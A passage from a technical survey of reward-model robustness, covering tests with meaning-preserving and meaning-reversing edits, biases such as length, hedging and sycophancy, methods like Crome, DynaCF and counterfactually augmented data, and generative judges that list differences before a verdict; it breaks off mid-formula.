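If a test had only five pairs and the probability fell in all five, p would be about 3%, because only one of the 32 possible combinations of signs is as extreme as that result.

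Zang and colleagues applied ten kinds of edit to RM-Bench pairs and tested 26 reward models. In the chat pairs, replacing words with synonyms produced a statistically significant fall (p below 5%) for 20 of the 26 models, when chance alone would produce one or two. Adding extra spaces around the punctuation in the prompts did so for only three.

The 20 included the cat scorer, with an effect size of 0.37, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.45. The Skywork model ranks 95% of RM-Bench's style-matched pairs correctly, so a model can evidently be accurate on small errors and still depend on particular words. But some of the fall may be justified, because a synonym can change the meaning slightly. Zang and colleagues describe these edits as altering the "semantic core" of a response, although they designed them to preserve it.

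A statistically significant shift can still be small. If the probability fell by about 0.1 percentage points in every pair, the standardized effect size would be huge but the practical effect negligible. Converting scores to probabilities can also hide large shifts in the scores. When the score gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, the probability only falls from 99.995% to 99.75%.

The test also flags only drops in probability, though a scorer that is robust to harmless edits should change little in either direction. Lengthening the responses raised the same Skywork-Reward-V2 model's probabilities, with an effect size of −0.38, so the test doesn't flag it.

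Because the edits are all meant to preserve meaning, a scorer that ignores every small edit would pass. A tester could catch such a scorer by applying the same sign-flipping test to the reworded answers' scores minus the reversed answers' scores. A significant positive result would show that reversals lower scores more than harmless edits do.

### Training a scorer to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less dependent on wording. They trained it on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and had a language model paraphrase every response. If s is the human rating and y′ is the paraphrase of y, the loss for one response is:

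(R(x, y) − s)² + α · (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The part before the plus sign penalises errors in predicting the rating. The part after it penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. With α set to 10, a difference between the two scores added ten times as much to the total penalty as an equally large error in the rating.

| RewardBench category | Standard training, original pairs | Standard training, changed pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, changed pairs |
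|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy after a change in all four categories, and by about half in the two chat categories. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with their original ratings helped less. In difficult chat, it reduced the loss from 16.6 to 12.9 points, compared with 8.7 for the penalty.

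The improvement in difficult chat came mostly from changes the model had not trained on. The average loss from those changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrases, the one change it had trained on, fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. The model may have become less responsive to edits in general, which would help it on *reWordBench* but hurt it when a one-word edit reverses the meaning.

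A simplified calculation shows when the penalty would shrink the response to reversals. Let the score depend on a single feature of the response, scaled to have a variance of 1, and let the weight that best predicts the ratings be 1. If paraphrasing changes the feature by an amount whose average square is v, the loss for a weight w is:

(w − 1)² + α · v · w²

This is smallest when w = 1 / (1 + αv). If paraphrases never change the feature, v is 0 and the weight stays at 1. If v is 0.1 and α is 10, the weight falls to 0.5, and so does every reward gap that depends on this feature.

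The effect on reversals therefore depends on whether they change the same features as paraphrases do. A feature that represents negation and stays the same when the wording changes would keep its full weight. A feature tied to particular words would lose weight, and if the scorer had been using it to detect reversals, the reversal gap would shrink too. Faulty paraphrases would do more direct harm, because if the paraphraser dropped a "not", training would push the scores of two opposite statements together.

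Wu and colleagues don't test this. They measured only changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, and they describe this as complementary to Shen and colleagues' work on changes of meaning. Their results give mixed indirect evidence. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, which could mean that the scorer responds less to content or that it relies less on shortcuts such as the boxed answers. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose in every category except safety, so the training can't have removed most of the scorer's sensitivity to content. But most of those pairs differ by much more than one word, so a scorer could still rank them well after losing some of its sensitivity to a single "not".

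A direct test would run the standard reward model and the paraphrase-trained one on the same reversals and rewordings. The training would have worked as hoped if it shrank the score changes caused by rewording much more than the score gaps caused by reversal.

### Equally good answers with different scores

The Ties prompts in RewardBench 2 check whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, define two measures for this. If a and b are two responses to the same prompt, and ε is the largest gap that counts as a tie, then:

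discriminative ability = probability that R(x, a) > R(x, b) + ε, when a is better

specificity = probability that |R(x, a) − R(x, b)| ≤ ε, when a and b are equally good

They illustrate the measures with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork reward model gave these scores, among others.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 |
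| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | none | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | none | −21.9 |

Someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner may well expect a singles champion, so it's debatable whether Djokovic and Farah are equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such preferences reflect context or bias, not objective quality. Even without that argument, doubles partners are equally good answers because they won the same title together. Yet the scores for Strýcová and Hsieh differ by 6.5 points, and those for Cabal and Farah by 3.9.

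These differences make a fact-replacing edit hard to interpret. A tester who changed "Djokovic" to "Hingis" would see the score drop by 20.6 points and might conclude that the score reflects who won. But changing "Farah" to "Sock" would raise the score by 0.5. The scores may depend partly on how famous each player is, but there are too few here to confirm that.

Good pairwise accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a scorer in which each step in quality adds a fixed number of points. Each response also gets its own shift, equally likely to be any amount up to half a step in either direction. A better response always scores higher, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But two equally good responses can be almost a full step apart. With ε measured in steps, they show that:

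specificity = ε · (2 − ε)

discriminative ability for responses one step apart = 1 − ε² / 2

For ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. So this scorer gives 81% of equally good pairs scores that differ by more than a tenth of a step, even though it never ranks a pair wrongly.

To measure real reward models, they used the Ties prompts, rescaled the scores for each prompt and set ε to 0.10. They then tried to improve specificity by grouping scores. Their method scores each response four more times with a random 2% of the network's internal signals switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It groups responses whose scores are probably close enough, then replaces each score with its group's rank.

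| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, raw | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

With raw scores, all four models separated most of the supposedly equal pairs. The calculation may make specificity look slightly lower than it is, because it treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. Some wrong answers are surely worse than others, and a reward model could reasonably score them lower.

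Grouping raised specificity for every model, but it also turned some real differences into ties. This effect is clearer on RewardBench 2's stricter measure, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. There, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5%, and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%.

The loss could be serious for one-word edits. For the Skywork models, Viswanathan and colleagues treated scores as equivalent when the estimated probability that they were within 10 points of each other was at least 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 5-point gap already means a 99.3% preference. If a reversal of meaning lowered the raw score by 5 points, the scorer would have clearly detected it, but grouping would probably erase the difference. In the Wimbledon example, Cabal and Farah could end up in the same group as Sock and Hingis, since only 6.5 points separate the four. Grouping removes small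 gaps whatever caused them, so it can't make a scorer better at telling a change of meaning from a change of wording.

### Edits to reasoning steps

*Process reward models* score each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, and not only the complete response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to edit solutions, in some cases preserving the reasoning and in others breaking it, so their results are relevant to both requirements. They measured how the edits changed two process reward models' scores for the whole solution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

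| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

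Both models were very stable under harmless edits, but they often failed to penalise a false assumption. The Qwen model's scores fell by 0.78 on average, but many fell by the full point while others hardly moved. If every change had been either −1 or 0, 22% of the corrupted solutions would have kept their scores.

A scorer can miss many individual errors even when its average fall in score is large compared with the effect of rewording. The Skywork model's score fell by only 0.15 on average after a false assumption was added. Its changes after rephrasing had a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a seemingly good normalised gap of 3. But its changes after adding a false assumption had a standard deviation of 0.30, twice the average fall.

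Some of these apparent misses may be reasonable. In the published example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution then continues as before. An unjustified assumption is a flaw, but the final answer may still be right. The Skywork model predicts whether a solution will succeed, so a small drop in score could be appropriate. Tiwari and colleagues checked by hand only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, so the labels for corrupted solutions that kept their scores depend on GPT-4o alone.

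The results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. In the main text, the Skywork model's changes cluster around −0.8 and the Qwen model's around zero, but in the summary statistics the Qwen model has the larger average fall. These results don't show which model is better at detecting a mismatched question.

Changing the numbers in the question gives the clearest evidence, because the label is hardly in doubt. If the question now says that Jeff's work is 8 miles away, a solution that starts from 3 miles is wrong. On average, the Qwen model met both requirements here, lowering its score by 0.85 after this edit and by 0.01 after rephrasing. That is hard to reconcile with Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors". Still, a model could notice that the numbers in the question and the solution don't match without checking any of the reasoning.

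## What preference training teaches, and what edited training pairs change

The preference pairs used to train a reward model largely determine whether it responds to length, wording or correctness. The formula for a single training step shows how much a given pair adds to the model's sensitivity to each.

### One step of Bradley-Terry training

With the linear head described earlier, a design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also presents, the gap is w·d, where d is the chosen response's final state minus the rejected one's. The Bradley-Terry loss L has the slope:

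dL/d(gap) = −(1 − σ(gap))

Changing the weights w changes the gap in proportion to d, so the gradient of the loss is −(1 − σ(gap)) · d. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, with a step size η:

change in w = η · (1 − σ(gap)) · d

The factor 1 − σ(gap) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong preference. It is 0.95 when the rejected response leads by 3 points, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, because pairs the model already ranks confidently barely change the weights.

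The factor sets only the size of the step. The step's direction is d, so the head learns from every difference between the two responses, in proportion to its size, regardless of why the annotator chose one.

Suppose the final state has just two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. Both weights start at zero and η is 1.

| Pair | Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Change in correctness weight | Change in length weight |
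|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Minimal pair | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Both pairs change the correctness weight by 0.05. Only the ordinary pair also changes the length weight, by ten times as much.

Learning from the minimal pair is slow, however. Training repeatedly on the ordinary pair produces a gap of 3 points after 21 steps, with a correctness weight of about 0.3 and a length weight of about 3.0. Training only on the minimal pair takes about 2,200 steps to produce the same gap. After the 21 steps on the ordinary pair, the model prefers the right response in that pair with 95% probability, but in the minimal pair the gap is 0.03 points and the probability is 50.7%. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well and still hardly respond to a changed word.

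Real preference datasets also contain pairs in which the shorter response won. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier measurements in which the longer response won 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference data. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs in the example, the average difference is 0.1 in correctness and 0.2 in length, so the length weight still moves twice as far at first. The chosen response scores higher on correctness in every pair, so with enough training the model would rank them all correctly, but reward models are often trained on each pair only once.

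### What the two-feature case leaves out

The example keeps the features fixed, but real training also changes the layers that compute them. Those layers could learn to increase the difference between "can" and "cannot", and the head would then learn from it faster.

Small differences may slow this part of the training too. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the gradient for the whole network into the prediction error, which is the factor 1 − σ(gap), and a part that depends on the distance between the two final states. If the states are close, raising one score and lowering the other require nearly opposite changes to the same weights, so most of the update cancels. When two pairs have the same prediction error, the pair whose states are farther apart gets the stronger update.

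The tenfold difference also depends on using plain gradient descent. Many developers use AdamW, a training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the example, AdamW would at first move both weights by about the same amount. But in a real state, information about correctness is spread over thousands of numbers that also reflect length and tone, so rescaling the steps can't be relied on to separate correctness from the other two.

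### Biases in recent reward models

If preference pairs teach style along with content, finished reward models should reflect some of that style. *One Bias After Another* tested five: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words and a longer version of the right answer of about 477 words. The DeBERTa model preferred the right answer to the wrong one much more often when the right answer was long. Several newer models did the opposite, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This fits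 the formula for one step, because removing too many pairs in which the longer response won makes the average length difference negative. Mistakes introduced while lengthening the answers could also explain some of the newer models' lower preference for the long right answers.

When the right answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge, although the hedge makes a wrong answer less misleading. An answer's position in a list of options changed results by 2 to 28%.

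In the test for sycophancy, the user's message suggested an answer. The researchers used only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest when the message suggested none.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
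| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B does very well on RM-Bench, yet a wrong suggestion from the user changed its preference on almost a third of the questions it had answered correctly. A right suggestion also made it choose a wrong answer about a tenth of the time, so agreement with the user doesn't explain all of its errors here.

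The researchers then tried to remove each bias without retraining. They averaged the final states of responses with a feature, such as hedging, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. The corrected state is:

h′ = h − (p·h) p

This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and the position bias in three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% before the changes to 69.3% with all of them together. The method didn't work well for sycophancy, because a direction that represented agreement with the user also carried useful information. Removing that direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

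Such a correction removes a competing influence but doesn't strengthen the response to content. In the two-feature example, deleting the length number after the 21 steps leaves the correctness weight at 0.3 and the minimal pair's gap at 0.03. Raising that gap requires training on different pairs, or on the same pairs weighted differently.

### Crome: changing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pair to the training data. The responses differ in quality in one kind and should tie in the other.

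The method starts with UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 preference pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists five attributes that make a response good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites responses one attribute at a time, changing as little else as possible. A rewrite can make a response better or worse, and the better version becomes the chosen one. The aim is for the difference d in the training formula to lie almost entirely in one aspect of quality.

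The rewrites only approximate this. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, for example, and the pair would then teach length along with clarity. To counter this, the team takes two responses and attaches a question that neither of them answers. Both are now equally useless, so they should tie. The loss for a tie is:

L_tie = −½ · [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

This is smallest when the gap is zero, and the corresponding step is:

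change in w = −η · (σ(gap) − ½) · d

After its 21 steps, the two-feature model has weights of 0.3 for correctness and 3.0 for length. Under an unrelated question, the two responses in the ordinary pair no longer differ in correctness, but their lengths still differ by 1.0, so the reward gap is 3.0. One tie step lowers the length weight by 0.45 and leaves the correctness weight unchanged. Nobody has to identify length as the problem in advance. The same step would reduce a preference for headings, politeness or anything else that still differs between the responses under the unrelated question.

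A reward model trained only on the original pairs first scores the new ones, and the team keeps those that the model misranks or is unsure about. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. This filter selects difficult pairs, but it could also raise the share of mislabelled ones, since a good reward model will appear to misrank a pair whose label is wrong. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses a stricter check on similar data. A second language model compares the original and edited responses in both orders, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match the intended label. That should remove many bad labels, though it may also remove valid pairs whose errors are too subtle for the second model to detect.

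The next table shows results for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial pairs, using responses to other questions.

| Test | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
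| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| *reWordBench*, average | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Crome didn't improve accuracy on new pairs from UltraFeedback, the training collection. It did improve accuracy on tests that differ from the training data, which makes sense if standard training had picked up cues that work in UltraFeedback but fail elsewhere. Its largest gain was on safety, and RRM still did better on difficult chat.

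The *reWordBench* figures, which come from pairs altered in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, should be read with caution. The benchmark wasn't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Crome was also more accurate before the changes. In a second set of experiments, with models that read both responses together and pick the better one, the changes lowered Crome's accuracy by a relative 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%. Crome was therefore somewhat more robust, but much of its lead on *reWordBench* came from its higher starting accuracy.

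Comparisons between versions of the method are more informative for one-word tests. Training on the quality pairs alone did worse than every version that included ties. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. The best results on *reWordBench* came from ties in which a language model rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected response's style. Ties between a response and its paraphrase also helped, as the paraphrase penalty had for Wu and colleagues.

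The quality of the editing model also mattered. When Google's smaller open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits instead of Gemini, the RewardBench average for models that compare two responses fell from 87.8% to 85.2%. This was still higher than RRM's 82.5%.

Crome's pairs aren't one-word edits, because a rewrite that lowers factuality can change a whole sentence. Crome's results show that training on targeted differences can improve a reward model's performance on broad tests, but they don't include RM-Bench or a separate test of reversals.

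### Changing how much each pair counts

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and give each one a weight ρ. The change in the head is then:

change in w = η · Σ ρ · (1 − σ(gap)) · d

In the two-feature example, halving the weight of pairs in which the longer response won would make the length weight grow more slowly. Skywork-Reward-V2's data selection is similar but coarser, since it keeps some pairs and discards others.

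Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, set the weights by checking how much each preference depends on presentation. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of the chosen response with plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone. During training, the software measures how these changes affect the gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

s = average absolute change in the gap + μ · share of versions that reverse the preference

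ρ = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If plainer formatting cuts a gap from 1.5 to 0.9, s is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4. The altered responses serve only to measure sensitivity, and the reward model doesn't train on them.

The formula uses raw score differences, so it depends on the scale of the scores. A pair whose gap falls from 10 to 9 gets the minimum weight of 0.1, although the preference probability is still above 99.9%. An edit that accidentally removes useful content would also lower the pair's weight when it should have stayed the same.

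*Patterning in Practice*, the source of the debiased Gemma 2 model discussed earlier, uses the benchmark to calculate a weight for each training pair. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. If the loss on a training pair rises and falls with the loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on them. The researchers then solved for the weights that should lower the hard loss and raise the easy loss, and retrained the model from the start. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

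| Method and base model | What sets the weights | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3 4B | Sensitivity to changes of presentation | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 8B | Sensitivity to changes of presentation | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | RM-Bench losses, all domains together | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | RM-Bench losses, separately by domain | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

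The figures are percentage-point changes in RM-Bench accuracy compared with ordinary training on the same data. The two methods used different data and base models, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

Patterning's first version raised hard accuracy but lowered easy accuracy, whereas DynaCF raised both hard and normal accuracy with almost no loss of easy accuracy. This suggests that DynaCF strengthened the response to content. But for the 4B model, the largest gains by domain were in safety (8.2 points) and chat (5.7), with only 0.8 in code. RM-Bench's safety pairs compare an answer with a refusal, so some of the improvement is unrelated to small errors.

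DynaCF's weights helped only when they were updated during training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them once, before training, hard accuracy was 38.5%, below the 41.3% for ordinary training and the 50.0% for the full method. Before training, the reward model hasn't learned the shortcuts that the measurement is supposed to detect.

Patterning had a more serious side effect. On RM-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The chosen answers were usually much longer, so weights meant to reduce length bias also weakened the training to prefer helpful answers over needless refusals. In chat, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while normal accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

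If no pair of responses differs in a feature, that part of d is zero in every pair, so reweighting can't teach the head to use the feature. Loss terms for intermediate tokens, like Nikulkov's, can make better use of the pairs a developer has, but they don't add comparisons. One-word errors are probably rare in ordinary preference data, so teaching a reward model to detect them may require edited pairs.

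### When edited examples help

The main evidence on edited training data comes from classifiers, which predict a label for a text. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple model to explain why such data should help. In this model, a hidden factor influences both a causal feature, which determines the label, and an irrelevant feature, which tends to accompany it. In film reviews, for example, praise is a causal feature and the word "romance" is an irrelevant one.

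If the classifier measures the causal feature perfectly, the best linear prediction gives the irrelevant one no weight. Noise in the measurement changes this. When the coefficients and the other variances all equal 1, and the noise has variance v, their formulas reduce to:

causal weight = 3 / (3 + 2v)

irrelevant weight = v / (3 + 2v)

The weights are 1 and 0 with no noise, 0.6 and 0.2 at v = 1, and one third each at v = 3. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect features act like noisy measurements. By this reasoning, a reward model whose internal states represent a fact weakly would put more weight on length or familiar wording.

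When an edit turns a reviewer's praise into criticism but keeps the word "romance", the word appears once with each label and no longer helps predict the label. Training on both versions therefore doesn't favor giving the word weight, even if the classifier measures praise noisily.

To test the idea, the researchers replaced words in a simple classifier's training texts with random ones. Before the replacements, the classifier scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the words that people had identified as decisive lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp reviews, because the classifier had been using those words in a way that helped only with films. The researchers call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text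 is far more complicated than a model with a few variables.

### What narrow edits can leave out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that this explanation assumes the edits cover every causal feature. In their example, a woman is standing next to two children who are eating pizza. A sentence describing the scene becomes false if "eating" is changed to "drinking", or if "two" is changed to "three". If every edit in the training data changes a verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so a classifier learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore "romance".

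They prove this for a linear model with two groups of causal features, where the edits change only one group. Under their assumptions, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training without it whenever the edited group carries less than about 77% of the causal signal.

The two accounts agree that training on edited pairs makes a model rely less on whatever the edits leave unchanged. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues treat the unchanged part as irrelevant, while Joshi and He allow that it may contain useful evidence. Joshi and He's assumption is more realistic when people or language models repeatedly make the same few kinds of edit.

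Their experiments support the concern, though not uniformly. They used the rewritten sentence pairs that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected for predicting whether one sentence supports another, and sorted the edits by type. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited. Training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, on insertions instead of unedited data raised its score on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered its score on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%.

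Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs rose as they included more types of edit. Adding more examples of the same kinds of edit helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples unedited data worked better. Edited data also lost its advantage with a stronger language model. BERT scored 60.2% on that collection with edited data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without. Today's reward models start from much stronger language models, so they may learn less from edited pairs.

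When "two children" appears with both labels, these classifiers learn to ignore the number. A Bradley-Terry reward model instead learns from the difference between two responses, so if both contain "two", the number cancels out of d. In a linear head, a minimal pair about verbs therefore leaves the weight for numbers unchanged, teaching the model neither to check numbers nor to ignore them.

Narrow edits could still do harm in other ways. If edited pairs replace ordinary pairs instead of adding to them, the model loses what it would have learned from the ordinary ones. Training on the edited pairs also changes the layers below the head, which compute many features at once, and could make the hidden states less useful for judging numbers.

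### Training on negations alone

Suppose a developer used thousands of correct positive statements, such as "Sparrows can fly", as chosen responses and added "not" to each to make a false rejected response. If the state has one number for correctness and one for the presence of "not", the chosen response in a typical pair might differ from the rejected one by 0.1 in correctness and −1.0 in negation. From zero weights, the first step raises the correctness weight by 0.05 and lowers the negation weight by 0.50. This is the same problem as with length, and the scorer could give "Penguins cannot fly" a lower score because it contains a negation.

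Joshi and He observed a similar pattern in classifiers. In the edited sentence pairs, a negation word in the second sentence appeared with contradiction even more often than in the original data. When tested on sentences that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on edited data were less accurate than models trained on unedited data, scoring 49.6% versus 57.5% on one test and 55.7% versus 63.3% on another.

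Starting half the pairs from correct negative statements would balance the word "not" overall, and training on the crossed test would balance it within each set of prompts. In the earlier example, the questions are about eating death caps and button mushrooms, and the responses are "People can eat them" and "People cannot eat them". From zero weights, the two updates for "cannot" cancel, while the updates for correctness add up to 0.10. A head that ignores the prompt can't fit both pairs, so reducing the loss on both requires using the question.

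Even with balanced negations, the training might not carry over to other edits. Joshi and He tried negation-only edits on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples with these edits and compared the results with those from the original data.

| Type of edit in the test | Original training data | With negation edits |
|---|---|---|
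| Negation | 62.6% | 72.9% |
| Single words | 65.8% | 63.2% |
| Short phrases | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| Quantifiers | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 57.1% | 65.4% |

Accuracy on negation rose by about 10 points. Accuracy on insertions rose by 8.3 points, perhaps because adding "not" is itself an insertion. The two small losses, of 2.6 and 2.3 points, are weak evidence of harm because scores varied by about 1.5 to 2 points between training runs. The training didn't clearly help with replaced words, the category closest to changing "superposition" to "entanglement" or one date to another.

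The negation-trained version of BLEURT is more encouraging because it improved on negation while losing little performance elsewhere, but it had a correct text to compare with.

None of these experiments trained a reward model on one-word negations alone, so the size of any gain or loss is unknown. The classifier results suggest that such a model would improve on negations, possibly on closely related edits, and much less on replaced names and numbers. To find out, a developer could train one reward model on a full preference collection plus balanced negation pairs, and another on the same collection plus an equal number of ordinary pairs. The developer could then test both models on antonyms, quantifiers, swapped roles and replaced facts to see how far the training generalizes, and on rewordings that keep the meaning to see whether the first model had simply become more sensitive to every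 edit.

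## Judges that write a comparison before scoring

Better training pairs can make a scalar reward model more sensitive to a changed word, but the model still scores each response without seeing the other. A *generative judge* is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its score or preference. Developers can show it both responses at once, so it can find the changed word before deciding which version is right.

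### Reading the two responses together

When a scalar reward model scores "Water expands when it freezes", nothing in its input marks "expands" as the word that matters. The comparison happens after scoring and uses only the two scores, so any effect of the word that didn't change the score is lost.

A judge that reads both responses can compare them inside the network, because attention lets the tokens of the second response draw on those of the first. The edit is easy to locate because every other word matches. If the judge then writes that one response has "expands" and the other "contracts", the difference also appears in a short sentence close to the verdict, rather than only in one word among hundreds.

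Writing also allows more steps of reasoning. A scalar reward model has to detect an error within a fixed number of layers. A judge can write that ice floats, that ice must therefore be less dense than water, and that water must expand as it freezes. Each sentence becomes input for the next.

Some judges have only one of these advantages, because they compare two responses without writing anything first or write about one response at a time. Neither advantage supplies missing facts. A judge that never learned the date of the first modern Olympics can find the change from 1896 to 1892 but can pick the correct year only by chance.

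### Differences first, verdict last

*RightDiff* presents a judge that must first list the differences between two responses. It writes four parts in a single output. The table shows an invented example, with a prompt about whether people can eat death caps.

| Part | What the judge writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | Up to six, each with a quotation from both responses and a label, "material" or "immaterial" | A has "can eat" and B has "cannot eat": material |
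| Criteria | Two to five rules that follow from the material differences | The response is correct about whether the mushroom is safe to eat |
| Verdict on each criterion | A, B or a tie | B |
| Final judgment | A or B, with a short reason | B |

A difference is material if it changes a conclusion, breaks a requirement in the prompt, adds or drops necessary content, or creates a safety problem. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge still has to list such differences and label them immaterial, so that they don't influence the verdict unnoticed.

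To teach this format, the researchers had a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, write examples for about 109,000 preference pairs. They never showed it which response people preferred. When it wrote the criteria, it was given only the prompt and the list of differences, because a model that can see the responses may choose one first and then write criteria that favour it. Software discarded an example if the final choice disagreed with the human label or if a quotation didn't appear word for word in the response. One of the four sources of pairs consists of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, which are similar to the minimal pairs in the previous section.

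In the death cap example, the first two parts require only careful reading. The third requires knowing that death caps are poisonous, and the instructions are less suited to a one-word test here. The criteria may not name the correct answer. When the larger model applied them, it was instructed not to supply facts missing from the responses or work out the answer itself. This may keep it from relying on a wrong answer of its own, but it means the training examples have no step for writing down the correct fact and checking both responses against it.

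### A reward for naming the right difference

The researchers first trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, to imitate 50,000 of these examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder pairs, which the trained judge had ranked correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The reward for each written judgment is:

reward = outcome × alignment

The outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The alignment measures how well the judge's differences and criteria match a reference list from the larger model's examples. If the reference list has K items and s is the match score of a paired item, between 0 and 1, then:

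alignment = (sum of s over the pairs) / K

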